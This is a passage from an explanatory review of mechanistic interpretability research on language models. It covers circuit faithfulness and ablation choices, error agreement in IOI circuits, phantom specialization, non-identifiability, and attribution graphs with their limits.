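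A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". Mean ablation leaves in place the information that a name should come next, but under zero ablation the circuit has to supply that information too. Neither score is wrong, but they measure performance on different tasks. The problem also appears in the more recent *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which searched for circuits that complete the documentation of Python functions, using replacement values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, from different models,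 had zero accuracy, while a circuit from a third model still scored 0.92.

Miller and colleagues also found that the IOI circuit's score varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that these outliers are largely harmless. They usually occur where the model has almost no preference between answers, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. This explains the outliers well, but when the model has almost no preference, even a small gap can change the answer.

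### Looking for the worst prompts

The second study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), looked for the inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from its model's. For each of three published circuits, it measured the KL divergence between the two outputs on a million pairs of normal and corrupted prompts. When the paired IOI prompts differed only in their names, the average divergence was 0.59 but the highest was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. In one of the worst cases, where Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the model predicted "Stephen" but the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob".

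The circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. The researchers guessed that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, although prompts about a basketball were also among the worst. The Greater-Than circuit was much more reliable. Its highest divergence was 0.60, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer was a valid year.

Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs can't rule out a larger mismatch with the model on other inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use verification software to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. So far they have done this only for vision models.

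### Agreement on right and wrong answers

In the worst IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list, the model is right and the circuit is wrong. Zhang and colleagues studied the reverse. They gave the model and the circuit the same list of possible answers, which for IOI is just the two names, and took the one with the highest logit as the choice. They then measured agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and on those that it gets wrong:

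correct agreement = P(circuit's choice = model's choice | model is right)

error agreement = P(circuit's choice = model's choice | model is wrong)

GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested four circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. A circuit counted as agreeing with the model on an error only if it gave the same wrong answer. The table shows the results under mean ablation.

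| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (Wang and colleagues) | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

On most of the prompts where GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name, these circuits choose the right one. For ACDC and Edge Pruning, this is partly because the circuit's average preference for the right name is stronger than the model's, as their scores above 1 indicate. That can't explain the results for the other two circuits. The search objective isn't a direct cause either, since all three automated searches tried to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts where the model is wrong.

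Error agreement means little without correct agreement, because a coin toss between the two possible answers would reproduce half the errors. When Zhang and colleagues ablated with values from individual three-name prompts, the manual circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%.

### Rare errors and close calls

Errors made up only about 1% of the IOI prompts used in the searches, so the searches put little weight on preserving them. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. They also ran a search on multiple-choice science questions, where Gemma-2 2B's errors made up 38% of the prompts. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but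 only 54.4% of its wrong ones, so rarity is at most part of the explanation.

Another possibility is that errors are mostly close calls. If the model's top two answers are only 0.2 logits apart, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse them, whether the model was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct prompt that had almost the same margin. On the same set of science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched prompts, below its error agreement of 54.9%. This circuit's lower agreement on errors therefore reflected a general weakness on close calls.

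Matching made much less difference on IOI. The manual circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the matched errors. All four IOI circuits still had a gap between correct prompts and errors under each of the three types of ablation tested.

Some circuits reproduce the model's errors about as often as its right answers. For the Python documentation task, Zhang and colleagues used a small model that has to predict the next argument name and gets about a third of the prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, a 500-edge circuit found by EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers. But the same circuit had a gap of 30 percentage points between the two rates when they used replacement values trained to keep its output close to the model's. A gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer of the right answers. The manual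 circuit for this task had a gap of 41 points under mean ablation and only 8 with values from corrupted prompts, mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find what the manual IOI circuit lacked. That circuit includes each head at only one token position. The name movers, for example, count only at the last token, and an ablation replaces their output everywhere else. An addition could therefore be a new head or an old head at a new position, which left 3,574 candidates. The search used gradients to pick promising candidates, tested them with real ablations, and kept those that most improved

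J(C) = A_err(C) − 8 · max(0, A_ok(C₀) − A_ok(C) − 0.005) − λ · size

Here A_err and A_ok are error agreement and correct agreement, C₀ is the original circuit, size is the average number of head outputs added per prompt, and λ sets the penalty on size. The middle term applies only if correct agreement falls by more than half a percentage point.

The final version of the circuit added 63 head-position nodes to the original 26. Zhang and colleagues then tested it, without further changes, on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

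| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.34% | 14.22% |
| Original, with a constant added to the subject's logit | 98.93% | 20.44% |
| Selected extension | 98.93% | 75.11% |

Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced 17 to 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. Adding any heads therefore helps somewhat, but adding the selected ones helps far more. The improvement also held when Zhang and colleagues used values from individual prompts instead of averages, and both kinds of agreement rose in that test.

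The extended circuit reproduced five times as many of the model's errors as the original, a gain of 137, but it reproduced 106 fewer correct answers. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, or 0.12 percentage points. The loss of correct answers may be somewhat larger than this test suggests, because on another 5,200 prompts correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, compared with 0.41 in the main test. The extended circuit is also more than three times the size of the original and still fails to reproduce a quarter of the errors.

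### How a bone changes the answer

For example, the extended circuit recovers GPT-2 small's error on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is "Sara", but the model and the extended circuit both rank "Courtney" higher. The original circuit ranks "Sara" higher.

The difference begins with heads that the original circuit omits, which carry information from the word "bone". That information changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The S-inhibition heads normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, but here they change the name movers' query so that the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. The original circuit already included all of these S-inhibition heads and name movers, but it lacked the input that leads them to the wrong name.

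To test this route, Zhang and colleagues patched only the changed part of the S-inhibition signal into the name movers' queries in the original circuit. The circuit then gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. In another test, they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with what those heads would have taken from a snack. This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely, but not entirely, through the S-inhibition heads. Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of a bone matters.

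A second route affects how well the name movers find the right name. On a prompt where the model predicts "Vanessa" instead of "Katie", five heads in the first layer change the information stored at "Katie". The name movers then retrieve less from that position, while the negative name movers retrieve more and make the model less likely to predict "Katie". Patching in the altered keys at the right name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. The original circuit included two of the five heads, 0.1 and 0.10, but only at the second mention of the subject.

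The object plays no part in the three-step algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed. These experiments are good evidence that the object does influence the choice in GPT-2 small, and they may help explain why uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found that the circuit's performance depended on the object. But the 137 errors include only errors that the extended circuit already reproduces, so 120 of them make up only about half of the 225 errors in the test.

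### A feature that predicts failure

The object also mattered in a study that began with the model's failures instead of a circuit. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 IOI prompts freely and counted a success only if the first word it generated was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255.

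The researchers then examined 24,576 features of the residual stream at layer 8. The feature that best distinguished failures from successes was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times as active on failed prompts. If the wrong sense of "keys" were disrupting the task, removing this feature should have helped, but accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The raw residual stream predicted failure as well as the best 100 features did. When the researchers generated new prompts with four other random seeds, "the keys" still caused most prompts to fail, but a different feature best distinguished failures from successes each time.

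The results are hard to compare with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose model had to choose between two names and was wrong less than 1% of the time. When the model can continue freely, "the" or "her" also counts as a failure, and "gave the keys to the" is a natural start to a sentence, so many of the "keys" failures may have nothing to do with choosing the wrong person. Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that their objects come from the original IOI lists, but "keys" is not among the eight objects that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for their version of the data. Still, Moghadasi and Ghaderi's failed ablation shows why Zhang and colleagues needed to patch signals into the circuit, since a component that is active during errors doesn't necessarily cause them.

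### What matching the errors would prove

Zhang and colleagues call exact error reproduction a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. A circuit can give the same answers as the model for different reasons. On the science questions, they added a fixed amount to the logit of each answer letter in a circuit from Qwen-2.5 0.5B. This raised error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%, but the circuit's components hadn't changed, so it explained no more of the model's computation. The patching experiments on IOI therefore matter more than the 75% figure.

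Researchers could skip this test if they claim only to explain how GPT-2 small gets IOI right, and leave the errors to a separate explanation. But the traced errors run through the same S-inhibition heads and name movers as the correct answers. The omitted inputs probably reach those heads on many correct prompts too, where they would change the model's margin without changing its answer. The test also requires a task on which the model makes errors. Zhang and colleagues left out Greater-Than because earlier work had reported that the model's top answer was always correct.

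## When different circuits are the same mechanism

A circuit search can return different edges for different prompts even when the model uses the same mechanism for all of them. When several edges can carry the same signal, a small change in the prompts can alter which of them a pruning algorithm keeps. A researcher who compares only the edges will then count one mechanism as several.

### Phantom specialization

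*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for this error by varying word frequency, which should not change the task. The models had to copy a word from a random sequence. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the right answer was the target. The researchers made four sets of prompts from words in different frequency bands, based on counts in The Pile and matched for word length. A fifth set drew words in proportion to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples of each set in five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

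At first the circuits looked specialised, and a researcher could easily have reported a special mechanism for rare words. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their combined edges than circuits from different bands (38.5% against 36.6% in the largest model). In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were also bigger. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits found on the more common words scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones.

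To check this, the researchers started with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other four conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

The ratio was between 0.81 and 0.97. It would have been close to 0 if the edges did something specific to rare words, because they would then have helped mainly on rare words. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Most of the added edges were also unstable, with 87 to 93% appearing in only one of the three searches for their condition. The researchers call this "phantom specialization", because the circuits differ in structure without any reliable sign that they compute differently.

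The edges found in all five conditions recovered only 14 to 71% of the full circuits' accuracy, but the edges found in three or more conditions recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. This suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one, because a single set of edges can contain two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues showed by mixing arithmetic with binding.

The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where copying worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. At that point the stream largely holds the finished answer, so copying it would work even if the model had computed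 the answer differently in each band. The gains from the added edges are therefore better evidence that the bands share a mechanism.

### Source-level and edge-level scoring

The result also depends on how researchers score a circuit. In edge-level scoring, the chosen edges carry normal values and all other edges carry corrupted ones. In source-level scoring, if a component sends at least one chosen edge, all its outgoing edges carry normal values. A head with one outgoing edge inside the circuit and 200 outside it would keep normal values on all 201.

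Source-level scoring raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest, from about 0.12 to about 0.97. In the largest model, a set of edges that can hardly do the task therefore appears almost perfect. Source-level scoring also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits with different edges from the same components become identical.

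Wang and colleagues kept whole heads when they tested the 26-head IOI circuit, so their tests also let information travel along edges that nobody had shown to matter. Miller and colleagues' retest of that circuit showed that extra edges don't always raise a score. Some of those edges may work against the right answer.

### A control with two real rules

A failure to find specialised circuits is weak evidence against them if the method couldn't have found them. The researchers therefore built a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find the earlier occurrence of a word and give the word that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

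They trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before running any circuit search, they used ablation to check whether the rules relied on different components. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. They then ran the same search and transfer tests on those six. The table compares the results with those for word frequency. Overlap is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

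| Measure | Word frequency | Two trained rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.39–0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.37–0.76 | 0.21 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.81–0.97 | −0.06 |

Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct. It might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their components, which is a more likely case in a large language model.

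A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement again found different circuits that transferred well between frequency bands. But the circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models the difference in transfer between rare and common words reversed.

The study covers one model family, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts. Its circuits don't distinguish between token positions or between features inside a component, so the study would miss any specialisation at those levels. Edges helped slightly more on their own condition, by 0.016 to 0.029. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation had already reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves little room for an advantage to show.

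### When several explanations pass the same tests

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. A circuit explanation is non-identifiable when several different explanations pass the same tests equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, that each copy X and feed an OR gate. A circuit can include A, B, both or neither, so there are four possible circuits. The table shows each circuit's output when everything outside it is set to 0.

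| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary inputs, three of the four circuits match the model perfectly. Choosing the smallest leaves two, and there is no reason to prefer either because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each component to 1 in turn rules out every circuit except the one with both A and B. Testing more ordinary inputs could never have done this. In a large network, though, the researcher doesn't know in advance which experiment will separate the candidates.

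In small networks, researchers can try every candidate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* summarises such a search in multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean functions such as AND and OR. The search found several circuits with zero error in the same network, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. These numbers grew dramatically with network size. Many of the circuits remained even when they had to be both faithful and minimal.

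*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines when different circuits implement the same mechanism in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparse connections had only a weak association with uniqueness. On simpler tasks, networks had one causal pathway but increasingly redundant circuits, so counting circuits would have overestimated the number of mechanisms.

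### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Language models show the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that work with every other edge set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of their IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both preferred the right name on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. The researchers call this close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46.

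Their own ablations don't support their conclusion that the model contains several distinct mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal use. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges and the rest of the model were still in place. If the second circuit were independent, it should still have performed the task. Either it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first circuit, or it works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, so it was biased against finding independent ones.

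The researchers then ran 20 searches and found 11 edges that appeared in every circuit. Random sets of this size would almost never share even one edge across 20 searches, yet they treat this overlap as negligible. The 11 edges alone ranked the right name higher on more than 90% of the prompts, and three of them were enough for 86.7%. Those three connect the input to the first MLP block, that block to head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output.

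Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head, which normally attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit. In the three-edge circuit, nothing from the prompt reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend about equally to every token. It would then suppress "John" more than "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. If this is what happens, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the full model doesn't use.

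When the researchers banned those three edges, no search on the whole task produced a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. When they searched each name order separately, they found accurate circuits without the three edges, and concluded that no edge is indispensable. But splitting the prompts makes the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can copy the first name without detecting any repetition. The new circuits may therefore solve a simpler task instead of solving IOI in another way.

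Looser search goals also produce more varied circuits. In repeated runs of Edge Pruning on IOI, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full output probabilities, and 6.4% when they only had to get the right name. Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this variety. If the output is roughly a sum of many small contributions, there are so many possible subsets of them that many will add up to nearly the same total. This explains why many circuits can give the same answer, but it doesn't establish whether the model computes the answer in many ways.

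### Explanations found in random networks

A search may even find a plausible explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and so found some that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from research on neural networks, including several incompatible explanations for toy networks with random weights.

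The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

When a test compares a model with 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the internal values of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on randomised copies of BERT. Most of what they detected was probably already available from the words themselves.

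The experiments covered classifiers, but the same test would apply to circuits. Circuit studies more often compare a circuit with random sets of edges in the same network. All 75 copying circuits, for example, beat 100 such sets. This shows that the search chose better than chance, but not that it would find nothing in a network with no relevant mechanism. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal tests to six published circuits, checking how well each preserved the model's behaviour, how localised the behaviour was and whether the circuit was minimal. Hand-built circuits passed, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

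### Removing the circuit and searching again

A more direct way to look for a second mechanism is to delete the first circuit and repeat the search, called a rediscovery test here. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, using a task that depends on whether a noun refers to a person or a thing. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour words such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", words such as "storm". They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small and in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

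The circuits were much more stable than the IOI circuits above. Searches on three different samples of prompts found circuits that shared at least 80% of their combined edges. When Punzo and colleagues deleted a circuit and searched the rest of the model, the best replacement had a faithfulness of 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and even lower in the other models. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacement had a faithfulness between 0.02 and 0.06.

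They take this as evidence against a strong backup circuit, but not against every kind of redundancy. A backup might be spread over many more edges, or appear only with different prompts or a different measure. The second search also added little to what the ablation had shown, because the whole remaining model scored only 0.01 to 0.06 with the top 20 connections removed, and a smaller part of it was unlikely to do much better. On IOI, by contrast, the model kept working without its name movers, so there was a backup to find.

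A shared early step could also hide parallel routes. One of the most important connections in the animacy circuits runs from the input to the first MLP block. If several later mechanisms rely on that block, deleting its input disables them all, and the second search finds nothing. A fairer test would keep the shared early steps and delete only what comes after them.

### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

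The animacy circuits also failed some transfer tests. When Punzo and colleagues changed both the sentences and the type of answer (names instead of common nouns), the full models were still 84 to 94% accurate, but the original circuits were only 5 to 52% accurate. Rai and colleagues found that for most of their 136 pairs of task variants, circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction. The copying circuits, however, transferred well despite having different edges.

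Good transfer in both directions is evidence that two circuits describe the same mechanism, provided that individual edges are scored and a control shows that the test would detect real differences. Failed transfer is inconclusive. When Punzo and colleagues searched again using the original sentences but with names as answers, the new circuits shared 40 to 70% of their combined edges with the old ones. This could reflect one mechanism that the first search only partly captured, or two overlapping mechanisms.

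The ablation that the copying study used to validate its two-rule control best separates these possibilities. The researcher removes from the full model the parts that only the first circuit contains, measures the damage on both sets of prompts, and then does the same for the second circuit. If the circuits are different mechanisms, each removal should mainly hurt performance on the prompts where that circuit was found. If they are two descriptions of one mechanism, each removal should affect both sets about equally.

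If removing either set of parts alone does little harm, self-repair or a parallel route may be making up for the loss, so the researcher has to remove both sets together. If performance drops sharply only when both are gone, that would suggest the parts can substitute for each other. Removing both together can also test for two mechanisms when there is only one set of prompts.

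## Finer units and whole-model graphs

Most of the circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The neurons in an MLP block can serve unrelated functions, so a circuit that includes the whole block may leave the mechanism inside it unexplained. Some researchers therefore build circuits from smaller units. Others trace everything active on a prompt instead of searching for the parts behind one task.

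### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of heads and MLP blocks with circuits made of single neurons. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its prompts. They then repeated the process with RelP, another gradient-based method, which treats some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants.

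A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt. The measure for this is reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. A circuit is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing other tasks' circuits does. For a task A,

specificity gap = (drop in accuracy on A without A's circuit) − (average drop on A without another task's circuit)

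If removing the addition circuit lowers a model's addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

| Units | Search method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
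| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks are consistent but barely specific, and the neuron circuits are the reverse.

Part of the first result follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and its per-prompt circuits contained 24 components. On average, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, whatever the task. If each circuit had 22 random MLP blocks and two random heads, every block would appear in most circuits and reuse would be about 92%. Measured reuse in this model was 91 to 100%. Removing nearly all the MLP blocks would also probably disable the model on any task. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up most of each circuit, but the gaps under EAP-IG were still only −0.6 to 2.7 points.

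Circuits for different tasks also contain some different components, which could have been specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and removed only the components found in one circuit but not the other. Removing those found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, the removal harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

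The search method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

The low reuse of neurons could mean that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts, or that different neurons do the same job. Reuse alone can't show which, but the IOI results suggest that a task-level circuit may miss features that vary between prompts. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also built circuits from residual stream features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half the IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's top 10% of features made the right name more than 100,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template,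 while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

Across the six tasks, the feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and a tenth of the size. Their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, so using features did not remove the trade-off.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt, so it doesn't require the same units to recur across a task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Anthropic used to study how Claude adds 36 and 59.

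The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for all the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the real MLP outputs with few features active at a time. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

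Substituting the transcoder for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement made the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test set excluded very easy prompts and those the original got wrong.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values in the original run. The corrected model exactly reproduces the original output on that prompt. The added differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

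The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. If feature s has activation a and its connection to a later feature t has weight w, the edge from s to t has the value a × w. When attention and rescaling are held fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph to keep the nodes and edges with the most direct and indirect influence on the output. They then group features with similar roles by hand. To test this account, they suppress a group in the original model and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

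Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. The completeness score, which is different from the completeness defined earlier, is the share of input to the important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens instead of at an error node. It is stricter because errors accumulate along a path. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step, only 51% (0.8³) of the influence reaching the output along a three-step path starts at the tokens. On one example prompt, the graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

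Later changes to training have brought modest gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) allocates active features across layers instead of giving each layer a fixed number, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008.

### What the graphs show and omit

Attribution graphs are good at showing parallel mechanisms. They record what each active feature contributes without first removing anything, so two active paths can both appear even when either alone would be enough. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception". When Claude names basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, one path depends on features for Jordan and another on the word "sport", much as Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia. When it names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes through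 Texas and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

However, the graphs cover much less than the whole model. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the published accounts, which the researchers chose from cases where the method had worked, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs' largest omission is attention. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the induction step that located it. They say this makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

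Error nodes can hide parts of a mechanism. Claude refused a malware request written in garbled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features doesn't show this suppression unless the researcher already suspects it and adds the inactive features.

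A graph can also contain steps that the original model doesn't take. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. Cross-layer features can also merge steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this loop, so it would miss part of the mechanism if the model uses it.

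Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A researcher comparing graphs could therefore count one mechanism as several.

### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled the largest gap. A head's attention score between two tokens depends on the residual stream at both, so they wrote each stream as a sum of features and multiplied out the terms. Each term measures how much one pair of features, one from each token, raises or lowers the score. They also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

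To do this, they replaced the transcoders with features extracted from the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of several heads. However, effects through MLP blocks are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

On the Sally prompt, the heads that copy the name respond partly to a feature at "Sally" for names of aunts and uncles. Removing this feature from those heads' attention calculation made Claude suggest generic aunt names instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many, which suggests that self-repair affects these experiments too.

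Using this method, the researchers also studied how Claude checks "The color of a banana is yellow?" They found that one group of heads responds when the colour and the fruit match, and another when they don't. Changing the input to these heads from yellow to red flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this.

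The method only partly explains attention, because tokens compete for a head's attention and the method doesn't automatically find what kept the head from attending to other tokens. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues traced Claude's choice to features that mark the correct option, but error nodes hid how Claude had recognised that option as correct.

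Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attribution required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than in ordinary GPT-2. These simpler graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

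### The case for neurons

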